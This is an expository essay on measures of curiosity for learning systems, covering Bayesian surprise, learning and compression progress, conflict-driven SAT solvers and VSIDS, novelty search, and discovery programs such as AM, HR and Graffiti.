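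AutoDiscovery, an AI system that looks for surprising findings in datasets, uses Bayesian surprise as its reward. But this measure rewards any change in belief, including a change for the worse. If the mystery coin is fair, a head on the first toss moves our forecast probability of heads away from the truth, from 1/2 to 2/3, yet the reward is 0.28 bits. If the second toss is a tail, the forecast returns to 1/2, and the reward is another 0.38 bits. We have learned that the coin does not have two heads, but our forecast for the next toss is the same as at the start.

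Bayesian surprise also depends on which hypotheses the reasoner has thought of. Suppose that the coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on for a thousand tosses. Someone who considers only different biases will conclude that it is close to fair, and the next head will produce almost no Bayesian surprise, as in the last row of the table. They will miss the alternating pattern, which would let them predict every toss. Baldi acknowledged that data can stop being informative about a set of models even when none of them is good.

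### Learning progress

Another approach is to reward improvement directly. If *e* is the error in predicting an observation, and *θ* stands for the state of the reasoner's model, then:

learning progress = *e*(before learning) − *e*(after learning) = *e*(*θ*ₜ) − *e*(*θ*ₜ₊₁)

Suppose the mystery coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. At first, the average surprisal is 1 bit per toss. After ten tosses with nine heads, it is 0.495 bits, and after a hundred tosses with ninety heads it is 0.469, the minimum to three decimal places. The first ten tosses reduced the average surprisal by about half a bit, while the next ninety reduced it by only about 0.03. A reasoner who follows learning progress would toss this coin for a while and then move on, and would never toss the fair coin.

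In 1990, the computer scientist Schmidhuber proposed using prediction error as a reward. He switched to improvement in prediction in 1991 because a system rewarded for error could keep attending to noise it can never learn to predict. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner later considered how children explore and built a system based on learning progress, called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which they described in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007).

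Progress is hard to measure. One method that takes little computation is to train the model on an observation and then measure how much better it predicts that same observation. If the mystery coin is fair and lands heads, the update lowers the surprisal of that toss from 1 bit to 0.585 bits, which counts as 0.415 bits of progress by this method. However, the average surprisal on fresh tosses has risen from 1 bit to 1.085, so the model has become slightly worse.

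In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested how much such problems matter. Their programs moved around a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in half the grid kept the same pattern, while cells in the other half changed at random on every visit, like a noisy television. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well each program could predict the learnable half.

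| What the program followed | Final error on the learnable half (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Learning progress, measured on the same observation | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Bhaskara and Wang's method | 1.86 |

Guessing grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the program that followed prediction error had learned essentially nothing useful. It soon spent all its time among the random cells. The program that followed learning progress did far better, but still worse than one that moved at random. Random movement works unusually well on an open grid, where a program can easily drift into the learnable half, so the experiment doesn't show that random movement would do as well in a maze.

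Bhaskara and Wang's method rewards the current error minus an estimate of the error that would remain after unlimited training. A second network, the critic, learns this estimate. The reward is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the fair coin and about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for an untried coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The critic's task is relatively easy because it has to learn only how predictable each cell is, not what the cell will show. After 400 steps, its estimate for the random cells was within 5 per cent of the correct value.

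Even a perfect measure of progress has a serious fault as a guide, because progress can come late. For example, a series of coin tosses might look random for the first thousand tosses and then repeat those thousand exactly, over and over. A reasoner's predictions could not improve until the repetition began, but after that every toss would be predictable. A reasoner who left after 500 tosses because nothing had improved would never find the pattern. Following learning progress therefore favours subjects that make sense quickly over those that take a long time.

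### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed a more general measure: the number of bits saved when a reasoner finds a shorter description of everything it has observed. If *L*(*M*) is the length of the model and *L*(*D*|*M*) is the length of the data once we have the model, then:

compression progress = [*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*)] for the old model − [*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*)] for the new one

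Including the model's length stops a reasoner from "explaining" the data by memorising it. Schmidhuber also expresses interestingness as a rate of change, ∂*B*/∂*t*, where *B* is how compressible the data seem to a particular observer at time *t*. On this account, data that we can already compress fully may be beautiful but are no longer interesting.

Someone who considers only the bias of the coin that alternated between heads and tails needs about 1,005 bits to record its thousand tosses, slightly more than writing down a 1 or 0 for each. If they notice the pattern, they can instead record a short program such as "print heads, tails 500 times". If that program takes 50 bits, noticing the pattern saves about 955 bits. They can make this saving by thinking more about the existing tosses, without making any new ones.

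Compression progress is a more natural measure for pure mathematics than Bayesian surprise. Schmidhuber's example is π, whose digits look random if one considers only how often each digit follows others, but a very short program can calculate them all. Finding that program would save many bits even though the digits stay the same. In physics, Newton's law of gravity similarly shortened the description of observations of falling objects. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large savings of this kind.

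A dark room and a screen full of static are both boring by this measure. The dark room is already easy to describe, and no description of the static is much shorter than the static itself.

Compression progress can still reward trivial discoveries. Discovering that a million coin tosses alternate would save nearly a million bits, far more than many important theorems would save if applied to the examples in a textbook. A reasoner who knows about alternation gains almost nothing from the next alternating coin, but there are always other simple patterns to find. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past helps with future problems, and acknowledges that this leaves out cases where curiosity does harm.

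The measure also depends on what we count as data. By 1994, mathematicians had searched extensively for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and found none. The conjecture already summarised those failures in a single line, so Wiles's proof made the record of them hardly any shorter. The proof looks much more valuable if the data include elliptic curves and modular forms, two kinds of mathematical object it connected. Someone choosing problems in 1980 would have had to know to include them.

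### Scores for work already done

Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise a more basic objection to information gain, learning progress and compression progress. These measures evaluate work after it is done, but a reasoner choosing what to do next needs a forecast. If it takes a year of work to find out how many bits a conjecture saves, the result comes too late to help decide whether to do that work.

The objection is weaker for Bayesian surprise when we can list the hypotheses and possible results. Before tossing the mystery coin, we know that heads and tails would each produce 0.28 bits, so the expected surprise is 0.28 bits. The same method applies to experiments. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe an investigator of a new material who keeps several competing hypotheses, predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, and runs the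 most informative experiment. They argue that AI agents built on language models mostly vary what they try without updating a model of their surroundings and using it to choose what to try next.

However, the calculation covers only hypotheses we have already formulated, so it would give the alternating coin a low score until someone thought of alternation.

A reasoner can also learn to predict progress from experience. Schmidhuber's 1991 system included a network that predicted how much the main one would change, and Bhaskara and Wang's critic does a similar job. These methods work best when a program meets similar situations thousands of times. Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain why predicting progress is harder in general. What counts as interesting changes as the reasoner learns, each example of progress may take a full round of training to obtain, and it is often unclear which piece of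 data caused an improvement. Mathematicians also lack the repetition that helps these methods, because they don't prove the same conjecture over and over.

We could also ask a language model which problems look worthwhile, since it was trained on a great deal of human writing on the subject. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that the model would predict what a human would want to learn next, which may not benefit another kind of learner. The objection is weaker if the aim is to help human researchers.

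### Does past progress predict more?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether the history of our progress on something indicates how much progress is left. They represent any object, such as a table of data or a proof, as a string of 0s and 1s. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. They then limit the number of steps the program can take, and plot the length of the shortest program against that limit. This plot is a complexity profile.

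The profile can fall or stay level as the time allowed increases, but never rise. For the first million digits of π, a program with very little time can only copy out the digits, so it must be about 3.3 million bits long. With more time, a short program can calculate them, so the profile drops sharply. A thousand tosses of a fair coin would almost certainly give a nearly level profile. Each drop represents a discovery, and the problem is to predict whether another will follow the part of the profile we have seen.

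Herrmann and Schmidhuber make the problem tractable by using a second kind of profile, which separates a string's structure from its noise. A model here is a set of strings that includes the one we have. "All runs of a thousand tosses with exactly 500 heads" is a short description of a set, but picking out one run from it takes another 995 bits. A more complicated model is an improvement if it saves more bits in picking out the string than it adds to the description of the set. If the last improvement came from a 20-bit model, and we have since searched all models up to 25 bits without finding another, the gap is 5 bits.

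The forecast depends on which strings are likely to occur in the first place. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions, or priors.

The **length prior** gives all strings of the same length the same probability. About 2^(*k* − *m*) strings have a shortest description of *k* bits of which *m* are structure, because the other *k* − *m* bits are noise and can take any values. For a given *k*, each additional bit of structure therefore halves this number. After a gap of *g* bits, the true last drop is on average about *g* × 2^−(*g* − 1) bits beyond the last one seen, and the expected further saving is about 2^−(*g* − 1) bits.

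| Gap since the last drop | Expected distance to the true last drop | Expected further saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 5 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 10 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.002 bits |

These approximations are intended for large gaps, so the first row is rough. The decline is still very steep, and it depends on how recent the last discovery was, not on how many came before it.

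Under the **algorithmic prior**, the monkey types programs instead of strings, which makes strings with short programs more likely. The expectation of another drop still falls exponentially with the gap, but rises with the number of unexplained bits. With the same large gap, a string with 64 unexplained bits has roughly eight times the chance of a further drop as one with 8.

The **speed prior** also penalises programs that take a long time to run. Once the search has gone far enough, the expected further drop is zero, because any remaining regularity would take so long to compute that it has practically no weight under the prior. A reasoner who believed in this prior would then treat the best explanation found so far as final.

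So under these priors, past progress can predict future progress only if it is recent. This would justify spending more time on a problem that has just yielded something and leaving one that has long been stuck. A stuck problem may still yield something, since strings exist with every possible pattern of drops. The coin that repeats after a thousand tosses is one of the exceptions, and a person who expects such coins should be slower to give up.

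### Uncomputable run times

This result is hard to use because Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert between the two kinds of profile by measuring time with the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it halts. No program can calculate this function in general, and it eventually grows faster than any function that a program can calculate. In a version for simple machines, the longest run that halts is 47,176,870 steps for machines with five internal states, and exceeds a tower of powers made of fifteen 10s for machines with six.

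Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that nobody could run a program for so long. They reply that the function removes the effect of the particular computer, so the results depend on the objects themselves. That is a good reason to use it in a general theory, because a regularity might be quick to find on one machine and slow on another, and no machine is the natural standard. But a mathematician still can't convert six months without progress into a gap of 1 bit or 10, and on the Busy Beaver scale the difference between six months and a century may be less than one bit.

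The choice of prior matters at least as much. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that any of the three priors describes the world well, since we don't usually expect a long, steady series of discoveries to stop abruptly. They suggest that weather, living things and some mathematical objects, such as the Mandelbrot set, have regularities at many scales, so each discovery exposes further puzzles. The whole history of progress on these should be informative, not only the most recent part. They have not yet found a formal prior that favours such objects.

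A critic might say that people judge problems by familiar features, such as a symmetry or a pattern that looks like physics, rather than by the shape of a curve, and remember that problems with those features have been worth the effort before. Herrmann and Schmidhuber answer that this amounts to choosing a prior: someone who knows that a string is mostly noise should expect its profile to level off early, while someone who knows that it encodes a mathematical proof might expect many drops. If they are right, a contradiction or an anomaly could also be evidence about what kind of problem we face, before we have made any progress on it.

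## Experiments on solvers that follow contradictions

The clearest tests of contradiction as a guide come from SAT solvers, programs that use contradictions to decide where to search next. They work on problems of pure logic, so their contradictions never come from faulty instruments or careless observations. Researchers often compare solvers by counting how many problems each solves within a time limit.

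A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and either finds values that make the whole formula true or proves that there are none. The formula is usually a list of clauses. Each clause is a set of alternatives such as "not-*a* or *b*", and a solution must make at least one alternative in every clause true. People use solvers to verify software, compare circuits and work out which software packages are compatible (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*). Checking a proposed solution is quick, but a formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments of values. No efficient method works for every formula unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

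### Learning from a contradiction

Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. Take a formula with six variables, *a* to *f*, and these four clauses:

- not-*a* or *b*
- not-*a* or *c*
- not-*b* or not-*c* or *d*
- not-*b* or not-*d*

There are 64 possible assignments. The variables *e* and *f* don't appear in any clause, so their values make no difference, but a solver may still spend time on them.

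The solver starts by guessing that *a* is true. The clause "not-*a* or *b*" then forces *b* to be true, because "not-*a*" is false, and "not-*a* or *c*" forces *c* to be true for the same reason. With *b* and *c* both true, "not-*b* or not-*c* or *d*" forces *d* to be true. Researchers call this process propagation. But "not-*b* or not-*d*" requires *b* or *d* to be false, and both are true, so the solver has reached a contradiction.

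The solver records which clause forced each value, so it can trace the contradiction back to its cause. *b* and *d* can't both be true. *d* was true because *b* and *c* were, so *b* and *c* can't both be true. *c* was true because *a* was, so *a* and *b* can't both be true. *b* was also true because *a* was, so *a* can't be true. The solver adds "not-*a*" to its clauses.

This new clause removes 32 of the 64 assignments after a single guess. It follows from the original clauses alone, so it stays true whatever the solver tries later. (Of the remaining 32 assignments, 20 satisfy the formula, including every one in which *b* is false.)

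The solver then jumps back to before the guess that caused the contradiction. Suppose these clauses are part of a larger formula, and the solver guessed values for *e* and *f* before trying *a*. An older method, which only reverses its latest guess and remembers nothing, could try "*a* is true" under each of the four combinations of *e* and *f* and reach the same contradiction every time. With twenty irrelevant variables instead of two, it could do so about a million times. A solver that has learned "not-*a*" skips back past the irrelevant guesses and never tries *a* again. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) proves that the advantage of clause learning over plain backtracking can grow exponentially.

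Learned clauses in real problems usually contain several variables, so each one removes a smaller share of the assignments. If the solver reaches a contradiction that doesn't depend on any guess, the formula has no solution, and the learned clauses provide a proof that a separate program can check.

### Choosing the next guess

Clause learning determines what to do after a contradiction, but not which variable to guess next. *Chaff* (Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues, 2001) introduced a rule for this choice, Variable State Independent Decaying Sum (VSIDS). One of the most popular rules at the time was to guess the value that appeared in the most unsatisfied clauses. VSIDS instead gives priority to variables involved in recent conflicts. In Chaff, each possible value of each variable has a score that rises by 1 whenever a newly added clause contains that value. The solver guesses the value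 with the highest score, and it periodically divides all the scores by a constant so that older clauses count for less.

Many later solvers score variables rather than values and reduce the scores after every conflict, typically multiplying them by 0.95. A point then loses half its value in about 14 conflicts. A variable that took part in ten conflicts in a row, but in none of the next hundred, has about 0.05 points left. A variable whose only conflict was the most recent one has 1 point, so the solver will try it before the other.

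VSIDS takes little computation because its scores change only when a conflict occurs. Moskewicz and colleagues found that choosing variables took about 10 per cent of Chaff's running time on some difficult formulas, while propagation took about 80 per cent.

The researchers compared Chaff with two other solvers, GRASP and SATO, on almost a thousand formulas. Chaff solved all 100 formulas in a set about microprocessor designs in a total of 457 seconds. SATO ran out of time on 32 of the first 41, and the researchers gave up testing it on the rest. Chaff also solved all 100 formulas in another set, while GRASP and SATO each failed on 19 of the 20 they were tested on.

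These results don't isolate the effect of VSIDS, because Chaff also used a much faster propagation method. They don't test clause learning either, since GRASP already used it. Moskewicz and colleagues ran a better test of VSIDS when they tried different rules inside their own solver. VSIDS made the solver about ten times faster on all the most difficult problems without slowing it down on the simpler ones. They reported only this summary, not the times for individual formulas.

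### Why VSIDS works

VSIDS was still one of the best rules nearly fifteen years later, but researchers did not understand why. Liang, Ganesh and colleagues (2015) studied it in *Understanding VSIDS Branching Heuristics in Conflict-Driven Clause-Learning SAT Solvers*, using 1,030 formulas from the 2013 SAT Competition, a contest between solvers. In many practical problems, the variables form communities, which are groups whose members share many clauses with each other and few with the rest of the formula. In a formula about a computer chip, for example, the variables for each component might form a community. A bridge variable shares a clause with a variable in another community.

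In formulas from practical applications, 61 per cent of variables were bridges, but the solver picked bridges for 80 per cent of its guesses. The figures for difficult combinatorial puzzles were 78 and 88 per cent. Setting the bridges may help by splitting a problem into parts that the solver can handle almost separately. However, the figures show only which variables VSIDS picks, and VSIDS might work well for some other reason.

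Liang and colleagues also explained why old credit should fade. A conflict shows that the solver has guessed wrongly, and the same mistake is likely to cause further conflicts until the solver finds it. A variable that keeps appearing in recent conflicts is therefore a good suspect, while one that appears only occasionally may be there by chance. Mathematically, a VSIDS score is an exponential moving average, which analysts use to pick out trends in noisy data such as share prices:

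new score = *f* × old score + (1 − *f*) × *δ*

Here *δ* is 1 if the variable took part in the latest conflict and 0 otherwise, and *f* determines how slowly old credit fades.

This led the researchers to vary *f*. They set it to 0.99 when the latest learned clause was at least as good as the recent average, by a standard measure of clause quality, and to 0.75 when it was worse, so the solver stayed longer in parts of the search that were producing good clauses. This version solved 351 formulas, compared with 343 for the same solver with a fixed *f*. The gain is small, but the comparison is unusually clean because only the rule for fading changed.

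*Learning Rate Based Branching Heuristic for SAT Solvers* (Liang, Ganesh and colleagues, 2016) proposed a rule for choosing variables that aims directly at producing learned clauses. It compared choosing a variable to choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, where each payout is a new clause. If a variable had a value during 100 conflicts and helped produce 30 of the resulting clauses, its learning rate is 30 per cent. This rate resembles the learning progress used to train curious programs, but it counts new clauses instead of improvements in prediction. A solver using the rule won the gold medal for application problems at the 2016 competition, according to *A New Rewarding Mechanism for Branching Heuristic in SAT Solvers*. *An Empirical Study of Branching Heuristics* (Liang, Govind and colleagues, 2018) compared seven rules and found that the better ones tended to produce more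 learned clauses per guess.

Solvers have continued to improve. Biere, a co-author of the solver that won in 2024, ran earlier winners on the 2022 competition's formulas, using the same hardware for each. The 2016 winner solved 237 formulas and the 2021 winner solved 284. Developers changed many parts of their solvers over those five years, so better rules for choosing variables account for only some of the gain.

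### Heuristics written by AI

AI now writes parts of the best solvers. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that AE-Kissat-MAB, the overall winner of the main track, solved 327 of 400 formulas, while the runner-up solved 321. The winner's developers had used language models to improve an existing solver.

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of five solvers from 2024 and had them revise it over 70 rounds. After each round, the researchers tested the new solver on the 2024 formulas and gave the agents the results. The three best new solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 formulas, which the agents had never seen. On the same hardware, the 2025 winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331.

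One of the agents' changes affected how the solver scored its own methods while running. At first it gave them credit for covering many different variables, similar to a reward for novelty. Later it gave more credit for conflicts and propagation, which Yu and colleagues found were better indicators of the solver's overall performance. They couldn't measure how much this change contributed because it was too entangled with the others.

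The agents also struggled to choose which ideas to try. Yu and colleagues found that they planned specific programming tasks well but lacked specialist knowledge, so in later rounds the researchers directed the overall strategy themselves.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

Mathematicians have used solvers to settle questions that are far too large to check by hand. One such question is whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy *x*² + *y*² = *z*². For example, 3, 4 and 5 can't all be the same colour. To turn this into a SAT problem, we give each number a variable that is true if the number is red. Each triple that satisfies the equation then gives two clauses. One requires at least one of its numbers to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue.

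In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for 1 to 7,825. There are 2^7,825 ways to colour the larger set, a number with 2,356 digits. The researchers split the problem into about a million smaller ones and ran a conflict-driven solver on each. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes.

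Besides using conflicts as a guide, the researchers chose how to split the problem by look-ahead, which tries out a value and measures how much simpler the formula becomes. Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose splits. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) describes a language model trained to choose them. It solved 53 of 100 competition formulas when allowed five attempts at each, as many as the best hand-written rule.

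The proof answers the question but gives no simple reason why the limit is 7,825. Each learned clause ruled out some colourings of these particular numbers, and few would help a mathematician working on anything else. Following contradictions worked very well for this problem, but it may not be a good way to find facts of wider interest.

### Where solvers struggle

Contradictions help solvers because each one proves that something in the current set of guesses is wrong. The solver can trace the cause and learn a clause that remains true for the rest of the search. But this happens with every formula, including those on which solvers do badly, so for a contradiction to be useful, the learned clause must also rule out a useful part of the remaining search.

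Random formulas often fail this last condition. They have little community structure, so a recent conflict is a poor guide to where the next useful one will be. In 2015, Liang and colleagues measured how strongly VSIDS concentrated on particular communities, on a scale where 0 means it treated them all equally. VSIDS scored 0.59 on formulas from practical applications but 0.03 on random ones. Moskewicz and colleagues left large random formulas out of their tests because none of the solvers performed well on them. The success of conflict-driven solvers therefore depends partly on which kinds of problem people want to solve.

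Highly symmetric formulas cause a different difficulty. Take the problem of putting 11 pigeons into 10 holes, with no more than one pigeon in each. A person can see that there are too few holes. A solver that learns why one arrangement fails still has to rule out the same arrangement with two pigeons swapped, because the clause it learned applies only to particular pigeons and holes. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that even the shortest proofs using the form of reasoning behind clause learning grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Chaff took 98 seconds to solve five small formulas of this type, more than twice as long as it took on any other group in the same tests.

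One remedy is to look for symmetries first and add clauses that exclude equivalent arrangements. A solver that combined this method with conflict-driven search won the main track of the 2026 competition by solving 276 formulas, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) by SAtRes, a research group that develops parallel solvers. SAtRes added the same symmetry tool, Satsuma, to its own solver and won the parallel track by solving 300 formulas, while the runner-up solved 282.

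Some problems need a different method. Clause learning can take exponentially many steps on formulas made of parity conditions, such as "exactly one of these two variables is true", but a version of the school method for simultaneous equations solves them quickly. Green and colleagues had an AI agent write specialised solvers for 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37 per solver. They tested each solver on formulas from its family that the agent had not seen. The specialised solvers were on average about five times as fast as the best of four recent competition winners, including the time needed to check the answers, but they did worse on about a third of the families.

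More than half of the specialised solvers used clause learning, but only 16 per cent relied on it alone. About 61 per cent derived a solution or proof directly from the structure of the problem. For example, one identified a formula as a problem about placing rooks on a chessboard, and proved it had no solution because it required more rooks than the rows could hold. Following contradictions is a good general method when a formula's origin is unknown, but identifying the underlying problem is often much faster.

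### Contradictions between vague beliefs

A solver treats its clauses as certain, but people are rarely that sure of their beliefs, which makes a contradiction less informative. If someone is 99 per cent sure of each of four independent beliefs, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that at least one is false. Discovering that the four can't all be true therefore carries 4.7 bits of surprisal, and should lower their confidence in each belief to about 75 per cent. If they are only 70 per cent sure of each, there is already a 76 per cent chance that at least one is false, so the same discovery carries only 0.4 bits and should lower their confidence in each to about 61 per cent.

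The cause of a contradiction is also harder to find in everyday reasoning than in a solver. A solver can retract its guesses but never the clauses in the original formula. If those clauses contradict each other, the solver can prove that the formula has no solution, but logic alone doesn't determine which clause to give up. Mathematicians faced this kind of choice when Russell's paradox revealed a contradiction in the basic assumptions of set theory. In everyday reasoning, almost any belief might be the mistaken one, including the belief that the others conflict.

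Vague beliefs may not produce a definite contradiction. Someone who believes that competition lowers prices might see prices rise in a competitive market and reply that competition lowers them usually, or eventually. This correction may be reasonable, but it gives them no equivalent of "not-*a*" to use in later reasoning. They could learn more by first stating how soon prices should fall and under what conditions, so that a rise would contradict a specific claim.

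## Experiments on programs that seek novelty

To seek novelty, a program needs only a record of what it has already tried and a way to measure how much a new attempt differs from those before it. It doesn't need beliefs that might contradict each other. This approach has worked very well for steering simulated robots through mazes, but much less well for inventing mathematics.

### Novelty search

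Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested novelty on a problem where the obvious guide, closeness to the goal, is misleading. A simulated robot has a fixed time to travel from one point in a maze to another. Some dead ends lead near the goal without reaching it. If robots are scored by how close to the goal they finish, one that has learned to enter such a dead end gets a good score, and it would have to move away from the goal, and so score worse, before it could do better.

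Lehman and Stanley were looking for a neural network that could steer the robot. They used NEAT, a method that imitates evolution. It starts with very small networks, breeds new ones from those with the highest scores, and gradually adds connections. One version scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal. Another ignored the goal and scored each robot by how far it finished from other robots' finishing points:

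novelty = average squared distance to the *k* nearest finishing points

These points come from the current robots and from an archive of earlier ones that were unusually novel in their time. Suppose that *k* is 2 and that earlier robots finished 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that finishes at 2.5 metres scores 0.25, while one that finishes at 10 metres scores 56.5. Once several robots have finished near 10 metres, another that finishes there scores low, and a robot has to finish somewhere new to score highly.

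The researchers ran each version 40 times on two mazes, testing up to 250,000 robots per run. They also ran a version that bred from randomly chosen networks.

| What the program rewarded | Runs that solved the medium maze | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

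On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 robots to find a solution, about a third as many as the version that rewarded closeness. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing at random. The comparison is fair because both versions used the same breeding method and settings and scored a robot only by where it finished.

Novelty also helped a simulated two-legged robot learn to walk. A search that rewards distance can get stuck on robots that lunge forward and fall over, whereas novelty search soon runs out of new ways to fall. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. The best single robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best one selected for distance.

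The results depended on how the program decided whether two robots had behaved differently. In one test on the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so robots on opposite sides of the goal could count as behaving the same. Novelty search then solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid did far less harm. Even with 16 squares, the program found solutions, though it needed about three times as many robots as before.

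When the researchers removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for rewarding closeness to the goal. The open ground had much the same effect as the noisy television, because robots could wander off into empty space, where every finishing point was new and none required them to learn anything about the maze.

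### AM's agenda

Programs that invent mathematics face a similar problem, because they can always make another definition. One of the first was AM (Lenat, 1976), which began with 115 simple concepts such as sets and equality. Each concept had about 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalisations, and most of the slots were blank. AM only chose slots and tried to fill them, which sometimes led it to create a new concept with more blank slots. Lenat estimated that it typically had thousands of possible tasks, of which perhaps six were sensible.

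AM made this choice with an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority. A task could join the list only if one of AM's heuristics, or rules of thumb, supplied a reason for doing it. AM had 242 heuristics (later accounts often say 243). It calculated each task's priority from the ratings of the reasons for doing it and the estimated worth of the concept involved. AM worked on the task with the highest priority until it finished or used up the time or memory allotted to that task, then added any new tasks that had come up and chose again.

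One of Lenat's examples is the task of finding examples of sets. AM had three reasons for doing it:

- It had no examples of sets yet (rated 100).
- It had failed at another task for lack of such examples (100).
- It had recently been working on a related concept (200).

A task scored higher if it involved something AM had not yet explored, but continuing an existing line of work added twice as much to the score. Other heuristics favoured symmetry, coincidences, unexpected values and concepts that appeared in many conjectures.

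The heuristics also led AM to new concepts. AM compared 244 random pairs of lists and found that only two pairs were equal. A heuristic then led it to look for a looser version of equality, because a condition that is rarely met may be less interesting than a looser one. The same approach led AM from equality of sets to "has the same length as", an early step towards the idea of number. AM later reached multiplication and, by reversing it, divisors. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, which led AM to the primes, the numbers with very few divisors.

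AM went on to conjecture that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. On its own, it produced no mathematics that was new to the world, and many of its less familiar concepts were worthless. For instance, it combined testing whether two things are equal with adding an item to a set. Given the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, the resulting operation tests whether the first two are equal and adds the answer, "False", to the third, giving {False, 5, 6}.

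### What made AM work

AM's successes don't show which of its parts were responsible. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider problem in artificial intelligence, where researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without always making clear the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques somewhat obscure despite its performance. Lenat's own account partly supports this. He called "symbolic instantiation", one of AM's ways of finding examples, a euphemism for a bag of tricks too hand-crafted to be worth describing in detail.

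Lenat ran some experiments on AM. Changing the threshold at which it judged that a condition was met too rarely had almost no effect on its behaviour, but a few key concepts, especially equality, affected it greatly. This suggests that AM's success owed a lot to its starting point. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, still called AM a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed.

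In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argued that AM's heuristics had guided it towards fruitful topics, but that it could not invent new heuristics for the fields it discovered. They also attributed much of its success to LISP, the programming language in which it stored its concepts. LISP has mathematical roots, so a small change to a definition written in it often produces another meaningful definition.

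The definition of equal lists is a good example. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items match and the remainders of the lists are equal. Deleting the requirement that the first items match leaves a definition of "has the same length as". A program that makes small random changes has a fair chance of finding this definition with very little judgement. But as AM moved further from the concepts Lenat had given it, small changes were less likely to make sense.

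Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could modify its own heuristics. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes its use in a 1981 tournament of the war game Traveller. Players designed fleets within an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, weighing some fifty factors for each ship. EURISKO's fleet won. Unlike an unusual definition, an unusual fleet can be tested in a simulated battle.

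In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines much closer, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed. Haase concluded from EURISKO that the form in which a discovery program writes its concepts must closely match their meaning.

### HR's measures

Later researchers replaced AM's many heuristics with a few explicit measures. Colton, Bundy and Walsh surveyed five discovery programs in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* and found that some ideas recurred, including novelty, surprise, complexity and applicability (how widely a concept applies).

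Colton, Bundy and Walsh describe their program HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, in *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*. HR scored each concept and built new ones from the most promising. It also passed its conjectures to other programs that tried to prove or disprove them, and raised the score of a concept that appeared in interesting theorems.

HR measured novelty by how a concept sorts objects into groups. Among the numbers from 1 to 10, the squares are 1, 4 and 9. These are also the only ones with an odd number of divisors, so the two definitions sort the numbers the same way. If HR had already seen that grouping often, another definition that produced it would score poorly for novelty. HR would also conjecture that the two definitions are equivalent, which is a theorem.

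One of HR's best-known concepts is the refactorable number, which is a number divisible by the number of its divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by 3. HR produced the conjecture that refactorable numbers always leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 8, and Colton proved it. The proof for odd refactorable numbers is short. They must have an odd number of divisors, because an even number can't divide an odd one. Only squares have an odd number of divisors, and odd squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8.

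A 1990 paper had already described refactorable numbers, but they seemed new to mathematics as well as to HR because the standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences did not include them. They have interested a few mathematicians but remain a curiosity. Absence from a large database is therefore weak evidence that a concept is new, and even weaker evidence that it will help with other problems.

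### Graffiti's Dalmatian rule

Graffiti, a program the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz began developing in the 1980s, used a stricter test of what deserved attention. It made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Many were bounds, such as a claim that one quantity is never more than another. A program can easily produce endless bounds that are true but useless, so Fajtlowicz introduced the Dalmatian rule. Graffiti kept a new bound only if it held for every graph in its collection and came closer to the true value for at least one of them than every bound it had already kept.

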